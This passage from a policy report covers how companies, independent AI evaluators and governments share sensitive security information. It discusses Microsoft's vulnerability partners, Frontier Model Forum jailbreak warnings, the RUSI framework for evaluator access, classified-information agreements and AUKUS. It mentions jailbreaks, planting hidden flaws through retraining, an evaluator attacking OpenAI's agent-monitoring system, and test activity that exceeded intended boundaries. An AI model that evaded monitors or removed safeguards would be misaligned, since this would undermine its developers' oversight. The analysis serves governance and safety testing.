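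Microsoft's checks in 2008 could not have prevented this, because the reporting rule did not exist until 2021 and no company can promise how its government will behave. Asking partners about their obligations helps only if the partners know what those obligations are and are free to answer honestly. A secret order might forbid them to tell Microsoft anything.

It is reasonable to expel a partner like DPTech for breaking its contract, but it makes little sense to punish the Beijing company for a law it didn't write. Microsoft instead limits what partners covered by that law receive and when. With six hours' notice, a partner could wait until the repair was public and still meet the 48-hour deadline for reporting to the ministry. If it reported at once, officials would have a general description and a few hours to turn it into an attack. That is probably hard today, but the six-hour limit will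 offer less protection as AI models get faster at finding and exploiting flaws.

The policy has drawbacks. It treats a Chinese firm with no known links to the security services the same way as one that regularly submits flaws to their database. It also leaves customers of Chinese security products less protected on the day of a release. FDD would go further and keep Chinese companies out of such schemes altogether. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese cybersecurity, told The Wire China that including them is still worthwhile because it helps the United States see what China can do. In November 2026 Microsoft still listed at least ten Chinese partners. Five of those ten had appeared on The Wire China's list of support units for the ministry's database.

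### Whether the AI agreement has an answer

The Forum's agreement has no published answer to this problem. Its membership conditions cover a firm's models, safety record and willingness to contribute, but not whether a government could make the firm hand over what it learns. The agreement limits how members use shared information, but a contract between companies cannot stop a government from demanding that information. The Frontier Model Forum does discuss reporting duties, but its concern is that they would discourage companies from sharing.

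The problem has been easy to overlook because every Forum member is American, but American companies have obligations to governments too. Anthropic, for example, has promised to tell US agencies quickly about significant jailbreaks. If OpenAI privately warned Anthropic about a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models, Anthropic might have to pass it on. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents from developers that sell models in Europe, and these might include warnings from rivals.

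If the Forum copied Microsoft's question about reporting obligations, some of its existing members might have to answer yes. The question is too broad for the Forum. A regulator that keeps a jailbreak confidential while checking that the company fixes it is much less dangerous than an intelligence service that might exploit it. Microsoft avoids judging individual governments by asking only whether a reporting law exists, but the Forum would probably have to consider which agency receives the information and what that agency does with it.

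Microsoft's solution would also be hard to copy. Microsoft writes the repair and chooses its release date, so it can safely give a less trusted partner a few hours' notice. When a jailbreak works on models from six companies, each has to build its own fix, and one may finish weeks before another, so no single date marks when the information becomes safe to share. Leaving out the proof-of-concept code may not help either, since a clear description of a jailbreak can be enough for someone to write the prompts.

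Excluding Chinese developers avoids some of this risk but leaves flaws in their models unfixed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 matched Fable in Anthropic's test of the Amazon jailbreak, and if that ability is dangerous, a new safeguard on Fable does not stop someone from using Kimi instead. However, warning an open-weight developer would have limited benefits, because the developer can improve its next model but cannot fix copies people have already downloaded.

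In its planned pilot with outside companies, the Forum will have to decide how much to tell firms that might have to pass on what they learn. It could ask applicants about their legal obligations and ask again every year, since laws change. It could also test an outside company's model and send back only the severity rating. DeepSeek, for example, would learn that its model had a serious flaw without receiving the prompts that exposed it. Its engineers would still have to find the flaw before they could fix it, and DeepSeek would have to give the Forum access to any model it wanted tested before release.

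## Independent evaluators spread across countries

Developers also invite private research groups to test their models. A list of approved countries works poorly for these groups, because the members of a ten-person team may hold passports from four countries and work in a fifth. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security research institute in London, published a framework for judging outside testers by how well they and the developer protect the information the testers see.

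### Where the groups are based

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has some of the closest access reported by any outside group. Since October 2026, six of its staff have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture.

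Other groups get less access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. In November 2026, it agreed to broader terms with four groups, but these are short pilots. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

| Group | Main base | Reported access |
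|---|---|---|
| METR | United States | Internal systems at Anthropic; saved versions and records from one large OpenAI training run |
| Redwood Research | United States | One employee spent three weeks with a METR colleague attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents |
| Transluce | United States | Six weeks with selected unreleased OpenAI models and OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | United States | The internal workings of OpenAI's models, including during training |
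| SecureBio | United States | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report |
| Apollo Research | Britain | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, with unreleased models and training data |
| Faculty | Britain | Named as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic before the two had settled the terms |
| Irregular | Israel | Early versions of o3, when the group was called Pattern Labs |

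A list naming only the United States, Britain and Israel would cover all eight groups, though it is harder to apply when it is unclear which country a group belongs to. Faculty works from London, but its owner, Accenture, is incorporated in Ireland. Apollo's team is working inside an American company, where the deemed-export rule could apply to any of the six who are there on work visas.

Evaluators also need secure premises. Most are small nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and few are likely to have the guarded rooms that governments require for secrets. Anthropic gives METR desks and computers, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. These arrangements protect the model but favour groups that can easily send people to the developer's office. A group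 in Nairobi, for example, would need visas and several months' rent in California before it could start.

### How RUSI's taskforce divided the risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on a taskforce that RUSI assembled from AI companies, evaluators, cybersecurity firms and policy researchers. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Thirty-nine experts contributed through the workshops and separate consultations, and some reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google's support for the project gave a frontier developer some stake in a paper about how much outsiders should see. The framework covers only private evaluators and closed models, not government testers or models that anyone can download.

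RUSI's web page for the paper groups the risks under cyber security, information security and the model itself. Cyber security risks include stolen passwords and logins that still work after a project ends. Information security risks include accidental leaks and a competitor learning enough about the training process to rebuild the model. Risks to the model itself include someone stealing it, altering it or getting around its safeguards. The paper divides the risks into seven categories, with harmful use of the model as a possible outcome.

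The paper's most relevant example is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Somebody then posted the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had checked who could receive the model, but its controls did not stop a recipient from copying it.

Few of the paper's other examples involve outside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and they call their risk ratings indicative. The framework is therefore more useful to a developer for deciding what to check than for estimating how likely a leak is.

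### Three levels of access

In their RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues write that there had been no agreed minimum for how much access an evaluator needs, citing *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They borrow three levels of access from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and colleagues to provide common terms. They then attach safeguards to each risk, and the table below matches those safeguards to the levels where the risk is greatest.

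| Level | What the evaluator can do | Main risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | Jailbreaks; copying the model through mass questioning | Review of the questions; a time limit; agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal workings and retrain the model on new data | Removing safeguards or planting a hidden flaw | Retraining only in a sealed environment; access limited to the task |
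| White-box | Also read the weights, the training data and full development records | Theft of the weights | Protected hardware that blocks copying; staff screening; deletion of data afterwards |

At every level, the paper recommends strong login checks, credentials that expire automatically and an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. A contract should require the evaluator to report any breach.

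Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access, because an evaluator could secretly make it unsafe for everyone who uses it later. Their list of safeguards has no entry for this risk, and the sealed environment in the table comes from their entry on jailbreaks. A developer that lets outsiders retrain a model could reduce the danger by giving them a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

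### A ten-person group in London

Suppose a London group has five British staff, two Germans, two Indians and one Chinese researcher. It asks a developer in California for eight weeks of access to a version of a new model that answers hacking requests the model would normally refuse. The request is reasonable because refusals can hide what a model can do. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators model versions without safeguards where appropriate.

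The group would only send questions and read answers, so it would have black-box access, which the paper rates as one of the less risky kinds overall. But the three access levels measure how far an evaluator can see into a model, not which requests the model refuses. Anyone who stole the group's login could get help with hacking from a model that never refuses. The developer should therefore apply some of the precautions it would use for deeper access.

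The tests could also go wrong even if nothing were stolen. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found model activity that went beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. It also said that some cyber evaluations are deliberately run with lowered safeguards.

Under RUSI's framework, the London group would first have to show why it could not answer its question with the ordinary version. The group would then undergo a security assessment. It would need a policy for storing and deleting transcripts, and would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours if it discovered a dangerous ability. After the August incidents, the developer would probably also want proof that the model could not reach the internet from the group's test network.

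Screening staff would be harder. The paper recommends it but does not settle who should do it or what should disqualify someone. Employees of a private group in Britain need a sponsor to get government vetting. The group could check identities, references and criminal records itself, but these checks would probably not catch a patient spy.

The paper gives no prices. As a rough illustration, the group might pay £20,000 for an outside security assessment, £15,000 for ten dedicated laptops, £1,000 for security keys and £50,000 for half an engineer's time over a year. The total of £86,000 is roughly the cost of employing one more researcher. Working in the developer's office would avoid some of this spending, but sending six people for four months, as Apollo is doing, would take more than half the group's staff.

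A nationality rule would make most of that preparation irrelevant. Under the wording of the US order of June 2026, the developer would have needed a licence to serve any of the ten, since London is a foreign destination. If the rule instead admitted citizens of Britain and Germany but not India or China, seven of the ten would qualify but could not show the results to the other three. If one of those three had written the test software, the group might have to turn down the work. Because eligibility would depend on citizenship and not on security practices, the same rule would admit a group of ten Britons who all shared one password.

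Nationality can still matter for security. China's intelligence law covers citizens as well as companies, and a researcher with family in China may be easier to pressure. A good screener would ask about this and might give the Chinese researcher work that doesn't require a login. This treats her nationality as one fact among several and lets the other nine researchers run the tests.

### RUSI's warning and the case for strict vetting

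In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 RUSI commentary written while the export order was in force, Hurel warned against treating access mainly as a national security matter. She was concerned that a few officials and companies would decide who could use a model, by criteria nobody else could see and with no way for rejected applicants to appeal. In her view, "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical description of access.

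Hurel expected excluded countries to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. She also thought that without a common standard, each company would have to negotiate with Washington alone, which would make it easier to pressure. The EU's AI Office can also demand access, but its powers are set out publicly in the AI Act.

She accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and giving some more access than others. Because formal standards take years, she proposes starting with published criteria for what triggers a review and what a trusted designation requires. The London group could then read the criteria before spending its £86,000.

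The main reply is that some models are too dangerous for light vetting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He expected that serious biological risks might soon follow. If he is right, one careless evaluator could do a lot of harm, and a developer would be justified in refusing the London group access until its security was much better than an ordinary small office's.

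This is a better argument for a demanding security standard, which Hurel's proposal allows, than for a nationality test. Nationality checks can also be too slow in an emergency, even if, as officials might say, they can check passports faster than they can inspect ten offices. In June, Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in time. The case for keeping some details secret is stronger, because a full description of how a developer tests its evaluators would help someone trying to pass as one. The developer could publish the standard and withhold the details of its checks.

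### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. It commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

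The reported terms of these pledges do not mention nationality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they assess. The companies are reportedly worried about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described proposals to have laboratory employees watch the embedded teams and to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Being based in Britain evidently did not disqualify Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic named, or Apollo, one of OpenAI's first four.

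Individual researchers have less assurance. OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It could reject someone because of their nationality even if it had no published rule about nationality. The pledges also don't protect evaluators against action by the US government. If the Commerce Department reinstated the June restrictions, foreign evaluators inside Anthropic could lose access along with the company's foreign staff.

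Accenture can meet a strict security standard much more easily than a small nonprofit can, but it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay directly for the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported an open letter in which evaluators argued that an embedded group should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. A developer that selects evaluators only for security may therefore end up with ones that have more reason to please it.

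Anthropic is also developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can publicly dispute. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is in the third tier, after several earlier reviews of Anthropic's work. One of these reviews, METR (2026), concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR kept its access despite this harsh criticism.

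SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review. The London group would probably start in the first tier too. Even after passing every security check, it could still need Anthropic's permission to publish its findings.

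## Security-of-information agreements between governments

A security-of-information agreement is a treaty or executive agreement in which governments promise to protect each other's classified information to an equivalent standard. It sets out who may read a shared document and what must happen if the document leaks. Governments can use it to settle once whether they can keep each other's secrets, while a private evaluator has to satisfy each developer separately. But these agreements cover only information that a government has classified, and companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models.

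### What the United States and Japan agreed in 2007

Japan and the United States signed their agreement on 10 August 2007, and it took effect the same day. The *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2007) covers "classified military information", meaning defence-related information that a government holds and must protect for national security. The information need not come from a defence ministry.

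The agreement between the United States and Japan matches each country's secrecy levels to the other's. When Japan receives an American document marked Secret, Japanese officials add the equivalent Japanese marking, *Gokuhi*, and the name of the United States, so that anyone who handles it later knows whose it is. Japan must give the document protection "substantially equivalent" to what it had in the United States. Japan's locks and procedures can differ from American ones as long as they work about as well.

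A Japanese official, whatever her rank, can read a document shared by the United States only if she holds a Japanese clearance and her duties require it. Before the United States hands anything over, Japan must assure it that she meets both conditions. The United States doesn't vet her itself. Every government building that handles the material keeps a register of the people authorised to see it, but the agreement doesn't specify how often officials must update the register.

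Japan needs written American approval to pass a document it received from America to any government, company or person in a third country. This is the usual form of originator control. Japan may use the document only for the purpose for which America supplied it. It may give the document to a Japanese contractor, but must first make sure that the firm can protect it and that the staff who need it have clearances. Japanese inspectors must visit the firm's premises at the start and periodically afterwards.

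Each government also lets the other's security officials visit to see how it protects shared information. The Pentagon handles any supplementary arrangements for the United States, and Japan names its own authority through diplomatic channels. Each side must tell the other about changes in its laws that would affect this protection. Microsoft now similarly asks its security partners about their duties to report software flaws, but a government is better placed to answer such questions because it writes the laws.

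If Japan loses an American document, or thinks it may have, it must tell the United States immediately, investigate, and report what it found and how it will prevent a repeat. The agreement sets no penalty, but the other side would presumably share less after a leak.

The agreement renews automatically every year unless one government gives 90 days' notice that it wants to leave. Information already shared stays protected after the agreement ends, although the departing government would then have little to lose by being careless with it.

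### How the EU–US agreement differs

The EU and the United States signed an agreement on the security of classified information in Washington on 30 April 2007. It covers classified information of every kind (European Union, 2007), so a classified report on an AI model would be covered even if it had no connection to defence.

It is also stricter about when sharing can begin. Named authorities on each side must first agree that the recipient can protect the information. For the United States, these are the secretaries of state and defence and the director of national intelligence. For the EU, they are the secretary-general of the Council and the commissioner responsible for security. Their officials work out the practical standards in a separate technical arrangement.

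Contractors are harder to include than under the Japanese agreement, because the government or institution that supplied the information must first consent in writing. If the Commission wanted a private evaluator to study a classified American report, it would need the US government's written consent, whereas Japan could clear and inspect a Japanese evaluator itself.

The EU also has many more potential readers. American documents go to the Council's chief registry officer, who by default forwards them to the Commission and all the member states. The agreement makes an exception for documents meant only for particular officials, which the US government would probably want to use for a report on a dangerous model.

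The agreement's definition of "the EU" covers the Council and the Commission, and therefore the Commission's AI Office, but does not mention ENISA. Sending ENISA a classified American report would probably count as a further release and need American permission. The AI Office could read the report but could not use it to investigate a developer if the United States had supplied it only for research.

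The lowest EU marking, *Restreint UE*, has no American equivalent. Japan likewise has no equivalent for NATO Restricted, so it normally protects documents with that marking as though they were one level higher, according to the minutes of its agreement with NATO, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The extra protection is safe, but it can keep a fairly harmless document from people who could otherwise have read it.

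The negotiations took years. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, the EU's mandate dated from 2003. The group complained that neither the European Parliament nor national parliaments had a say in the result.

### American rules on what an ally may see

Neither agreement entitles anyone to a particular document. American policy is to share classified military information only when there is "a clearly defined benefit to the United States", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). U.S. Forces Japan gives its staff nearly the same rule, even though Japan is a treaty ally. STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems Access* (2026), a copy of an American security checklist, still cites the 1992 directive.

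Before releasing a document, an official must find that it meets all five of the directive's criteria:

- Disclosure fits American foreign policy toward the recipient country.
- It fits American military and security objectives, including the risk if the information leaks.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States will get a benefit at least equal in value to what it gives away.
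- The disclosure includes only what its purpose requires.

Signing a security-of-information agreement helps a foreign government meet only one of these criteria, the one on protection, and only partly. The directive treats an agreement as evidence that the government intends to protect American secrets. Officials normally judge whether it is able to protect them by using embassy assessments, CIA risk assessments, reports by visiting survey teams and the country's past record.

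A separate national policy divides military information into eight categories, such as applied research and military intelligence, and sets the highest classification level that officials may release to each government in each category. Japan might therefore qualify for Secret information in one category but not in another. To exceed a government's limit, officials need an exception from the secretary of defence, the deputy secretary or an interagency committee. The committee also helps negotiate security agreements and reports each year to the National Security Council on the exceptions it has approved, according to a US security handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

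This qualifying list is much more detailed than the one in Commerce's letter on Mythos 5 because it depends on the kind of information as well as the recipient. It is also hard for an outsider to use. Officials receive the underlying policy only if they need it for their work, so an ally may not know its own ceiling. The directive also instructs officials to avoid giving foreign governments a false impression that information is available. Where practical, they remove references to documents they can't release, and they discourage the release of bibliographies, so an ally may never learn that a report exists.

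When several countries attend a classified meeting, American officials may share information only up to the classification level that every attending country may receive. If American officials briefed the nine other founding members of the network of AI institutes together, the lowest member's limit would apply to all of them, so the United States would probably brief Britain separately.

The directive's one exception for emergencies allows an American commander, during actual or imminent hostilities, to give information classified up to Top Secret to a participating allied force that needs it. A jailbreak that works on models in several countries would not qualify, however urgent.

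### Japan's clearances for economic secrets

An agreement is of little use if the recipient's experts can't get clearances. Japan already had a law on "specially designated secrets", but in May 2024 it adopted another to protect information about economic security. According to a March 2026 briefing by KDDI Research, part of a Japanese telecoms group, the government was worried about broken supply chains, cyberattacks on infrastructure and advanced technology leaking abroad. The law, which came into force in May 2025, lets agencies designate such information as critical and vet the people who need to see it, including employees of approved companies. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) reported that the law was meant to bring Japan's standards into line with those of Western countries.

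Between 16 May and the end of 2025, nine agencies made 20 designations under the law and two agencies cleared 18 people, according to the Japanese government's June 2026 summary of its report to parliament. All 18 were officials, and no company employee had yet been vetted. At the end of 2025, the government held 43 documents containing designated information.

Nineteen months after passing its new clearance law, Japan had cleared roughly a few dozen people under it. That figure excludes people cleared under the older secrecy law, and new systems usually start slowly. The system's small scale also made it easy to check. Japan's inspector of public records examined 12 designations up to March 2026, found them all proper and asked for one correction to how an agency had recorded and marked information. But AI developers can release several models in 19 months, and a country that starts building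 such a system only when it first wants a classified report will probably not finish in time to receive that report.

An older agreement doesn't automatically cover a new domestic category of information. Japan's 2007 agreement with the United States covers defence-related information, so it might not cover a Japanese study of how AI could disrupt a port or a power company. Japan's more recent agreements are broader. The *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United Kingdom* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) covers classified information in general, as does Japan's agreement with Canada. Japan and Canada signed theirs on 8 July 2025, and it came into force about six months later, on 15 January 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026).

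### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both have security agreements with the United States and both face North Korean missiles, but for a long time they had no such agreement with each other. They expected to sign one in 2012, but South Korea postponed the signing because of opposition at home, according to the Reuters report *South Korea, Japan agree intelligence-sharing on North Korea threat* (Lincoln Daily News, 2016). Many South Koreans remained bitter about Japan's colonial rule from 1910 to 1945.

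South Korea and Japan finally signed their agreement to share military intelligence on 23 November 2016. A Gallup Korea survey had found that 59% of respondents opposed it. IBTimes UK's *South Korea and Japan agree to share military intelligence* reported that South Korea already had similar pacts with more than 30 countries, including Russia. This suggests that the public objected to Japan as the partner rather than to sharing secrets in general.

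Most of the *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic of Korea* follows the US–Japan text closely, but it does not cover Top Secret material.

| | US–Japan (2007) | EU–US (2007) | Japan–South Korea (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Defence-related | Any classified information | Defence-related |
| Highest level | Top Secret | Top Secret | Secret |
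| Before a contractor sees it | Recipient government checks the firm and its staff | Same, and the supplier must consent in writing | Recipient government checks the firm and its staff |
| How it ends | 90 days' notice before the yearly renewal | 90 days' notice at any time | 90 days' notice before the yearly renewal |

In 2019, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, nearly ended the country's General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA) with Japan over a trade dispute, but he kept it, according to MDWiki's *GSOMIA*. A trade dispute doesn't make either country's storage less secure or its officials less trustworthy, so both could have met every security condition in the agreement and still lost access to new information from the other.

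The yearly renewal makes leaving fairly easy. Because the agreement dates from 23 November, a government that wants to leave has to give notice by about 25 August, which gives the other side three months to prepare. That may be enough for a military staff to find another source, but it would be awkward for two AI institutes halfway through a joint test.

### A report sent to Tokyo and wanted in Seoul

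Suppose a US Defense Department laboratory tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives trained biologists real help with a dangerous pathogen. (This would be separate from the classified benchmarking that President Trump ordered in June 2026, which concerns hacking.) The laboratory writes a report and classifies it Secret. An appendix supplied by the developer explains how the model's safeguards work.

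If Japan asked for the report, an official from the part of the Pentagon that wrote it would check Japan's disclosure ceiling and apply the five criteria. The United States might benefit because Japanese testers could look for the same ability in other models. It is less clear which of the eight categories a report on a commercial AI model belongs to, and someone may also question whether it is defence-related enough for the 2007 agreement. If CAISI had written the report, the Pentagon could not release it without CAISI's consent.

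The directive forbids officials to disclose a private firm's trade secrets, such as those in the appendix, without the owner's consent, unless a law authorises it. If the developer refuses, the official can remove the appendix and send the rest. Japanese officials would then learn what the model can do but much less about why its safeguards failed.

Japan confirms that the people who will read the report have clearances and need it for their work. The report then travels through government channels, either over an encrypted system or on paper in two sealed envelopes, with a receipt for the final recipient to sign. In Tokyo, officials stamp it *Gokuhi* and enter it in their records. If it has to be in Japanese, someone with a clearance translates it.

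The best person to judge the report may be a university biologist who tests models for Japan's AI institute but has no clearance. The government can treat her university as a contractor, vet her and inspect her laboratory, but this could take months. Until then, the report's readers may be defence officials who are entitled to see it but can't tell how serious the biological findings are.

South Korean officials now hear a rumour about the report and ask Japan for a copy. Japan can't send it, and may not be able to admit having it. Under the Pentagon's standard conditions, a recipient needs written permission even to tell a third country that it has the information. The Japan–South Korea agreement would govern how South Korea protected the report once Japan was free to share it, but it doesn't release Japan from its promise to the United States.

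Japan can ask the United States for approval to share the report, or South Korea can request it directly under its own 1987 agreement with the United States. In either case, American officials must decide separately whether South Korea can receive it, using South Korea's classification ceiling and the same criteria. The 2007 agreement sets no deadline for them to answer Japan. If the laboratory had classified the report Top Secret, Japan could not have sent it to South Korea under the 2016 agreement, even with American approval.

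Japan and South Korea can share information through the Pentagon on one subject. In December 2014, while their bilateral agreement was still stalled, the Japanese, South Korean and US defence ministries signed the *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement Concerning the Nuclear and Missile Threats Posed by North Korea* (2014). Japan gives information to the Pentagon, which adds an American marking and passes it to South Korea under the US–South Korea agreement. South Korea sends information to Japan the same way. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and it covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats, so the governments could not use it to share the pathogen report. But it required no new treaty, and the three governments could write a similar document about dangerous AI capabilities.

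If Japan's own testers find the same ability in a different model, Japan owns that result and could send it to South Korea under the 2016 agreement, provided it counts as defence-related. But if the testers used prompts from the American report, their result would probably contain American information, and Japan would need permission again. An institute that receives classified warnings therefore has a good reason to keep some of its testers from seeing them.

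### How well this would work for AI

These agreements allow governments to share information but do not require them to. Each covers information that one side has already decided to provide. Even the closest American ally therefore has no assurance of receiving an AI warning. Britain, a Five Eyes member, still faced the testing delay that the White House reportedly requested in September 2026.

However, the agreements are already in force, and officials know how to use them. Negotiating a new treaty for AI could easily take as long as the EU–US agreement did, and the models that prompted it would be obsolete before governments signed it. The existing agreements also settle questions that the AI schemes of 2026 mostly left open, such as who confirms that a recipient is trustworthy and what happens after a leak.

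These agreements are also easy to extend. The US–Japan agreement allows supplementary arrangements, and the 2007 EU–US agreement allows further compatible agreements. A Council of the European Union text on launching Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, relies on the EU–US agreement and its associated security arrangement. Galileo is a reasonable precedent for AI because it is a civilian programme with a lot of sensitive technology. A supplement on AI could name the testing institutes on each side and set a deadline for answering requests to share information with a third country. Britain and Canada similarly plan to use Five Eyes channels for AI.

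It is hard to judge whether these agreements have worked. They have lasted a long time, and the one between Japan and South Korea remained in force despite a serious dispute. But a government reports a loss privately to the government that supplied the information, so outsiders can't tell how often leaks happen or whether inspections detect problems.

Company information is the larger problem. A jailbreak report that a developer sends directly to the Japanese government has no government classification, so the 2007 agreement covering Japan does not protect it. Both 2007 agreements require recipients to respect trade secrets only when they are contained in classified material. To protect unclassified information, the developer needs a contract or a law such as Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

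The US government could bring the report within the agreement by taking a copy and classifying it. This would give the developer stronger protection abroad, but it would also let American officials decide who sees the report. The developer's engineers might need security clearances to read the government's analysis of their own model, and many are foreign nationals who would struggle to get them. Developers might well prefer to send a report under an ordinary confidentiality contract, even if that is a weaker defence against spies.

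A less demanding level of protection would suit much of this information better. Under the EU–US agreement, readers need a clearance for documents marked *Confidentiel UE* and above, but not necessarily for *Restreint UE*. A similar level for AI test results could let uncleared researchers read them under clear rules on storage and onward sharing. The United States has a label for sensitive information that isn't classified, "controlled unclassified information", but the agreement does not match it to *Restreint UE*. American officials also face limits on sharing such material with foreign colleagues. U.S. Air Force rules, for example, require them to comply with export law and get a formal disclosure decision first.

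## Qualifying lists: AUKUS authorised users and the AI Diffusion Rule

A qualifying list can name organisations or whole countries, and the United States has recently tried both. Since September 2024, AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has allowed vetted British and Australian organisations to receive most American military technology without a licence. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 destinations easier access to American AI chips and model weights, but the Commerce Department abandoned it four months later. The AUKUS list covers military technology, so it would not normally help anyone share a jailbreak report, but it shows in detail how governments can admit foreign organisations one at a time.

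### What the AUKUS exemption allows

The State Department regulates American weapons, and related designs and technical help, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An American company normally needs a licence before it sends a controlled drawing to a British supplier. The department's interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), removed that requirement for qualifying trade among the three AUKUS countries from 1 September 2024.

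*Export Control Changes for the AUKUS Partnership*, a set of slides by Johnson, Heidema and other American, British and Australian officials, lists three conditions for the exemption. The item must stay within the three countries, everyone involved must qualify, and the item must not be on a list of excluded technologies. Sales large enough to need certification to Congress still require a licence.

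The rules on who qualifies favour American companies. An American company qualifies if it has registered with the State Department as an arms exporter and has not lost its eligibility. A British or Australian company has to apply to become an authorised user, as does any other British or Australian business with access to the item, often including the freight forwarder. If one party to a deal does not qualify, the exemption does not apply to any part of the deal.

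Citizenship matters less once an organisation is on the list. A separate exemption lets its British or Australian employees who also hold another nationality see classified items if they have a clearance equivalent to Secret from one of the three governments. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models had no such exemption, so a clearance did not help a British tester.

### How a firm joins

In Britain, a senior company official fills in an expression of interest for the Ministry of Defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2024) says reviewers focus particularly on the risk that the company will divert items to undesirable users. If the company passes, the ministry nominates it to the US State Department for a separate review. The UK government's *AUKUS authorised user community guidance note* (2024) says this could take up to 60 days. If the State Department has no concerns, the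 company goes on the list.

The company also needs a British open licence, because Britain controls its own exports. The trade department checks that the company is an authorised user before registering it, according to the UK government's *Open general licence (AUKUS nations) guidance note*.

The ministry started with a small pilot group, then planned to admit members of an older defence trade treaty, followed by companies with which it already had secure relationships. This order saved vetting time but put newcomers last, so a small AI testing firm with no defence contracts would have had a long wait.

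Defence Export Controls' *Access Types* (2024) describes two kinds of access that Australia offers companies. For partial access, the Australian government certifies a company as an "AUKUS Authorised User", which then needs no Australian permit to deal with any person or organisation in the three AUKUS countries. A company with full access, called an "Australian Authorized User", can also use the American exemption. Full access requires American certification, which can take up to 120 days, and for American-controlled items the company may deal only with others that qualify under the American rules.

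A company using the Australian exemption must notify the government before each export and keep records for five years, according to Defence Export Controls' *AUKUS Licence-free Environment* (2024). Breaking Australia's export control laws can mean up to ten years in prison and a fine of A$825,000.

One commenter told the U.S. State Department that it was counterproductive to vet organisations the British or Australian government had already vetted. The department replied that approval by both the U.S. and the partner government makes the vetting comprehensive. Each government probably knows things the other doesn't, but the second review adds weeks.

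### Checking the list and leaving it

The list of authorised users is on a State Department website that requires a login, and senders must check that the recipient is still listed. Commenters asked for a spreadsheet or a direct connection to their screening software. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final rule published on 30 December, says only that the department is exploring upgrades. By contrast, Australia publishes the list of members of the older treaty scheme in a document anyone can download from the Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Community membership* page.

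The process for leaving the list is less clear. In 2024 a commenter suggested giving each entry validity dates and telling users about removals, and the department promised guidance. When someone later asked for public notice of removals, the department answered that the list is the official record and that users must check it for changes themselves. A British partner that had not rechecked the list could therefore unknowingly send a controlled drawing to an Australian company that had been removed.

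The text of the exemption does not set out grounds for removing a foreign user or a right of appeal. Users sign separate terms that the governments agreed on, and users must report changes to their corporate information. The British and Australian guidance originally had different reporting requirements, and the U.S. Department of State changed the British terms after a complaint.

### What the exemption leaves out

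Items on the Excluded Technology List still need a licence or another exemption even when both parties qualify. The list includes many missile components, launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and classified equipment for electronic intelligence and countermeasures. It also covers much of the design and manufacturing knowledge for crewed submarines, although supplying nuclear-powered submarines to Australia is the best-known part of AUKUS. One commenter warned that this entry would disrupt the submarine programme. The department kept it, saying it needed to continue reviewing such transfers to protect critical technologies.

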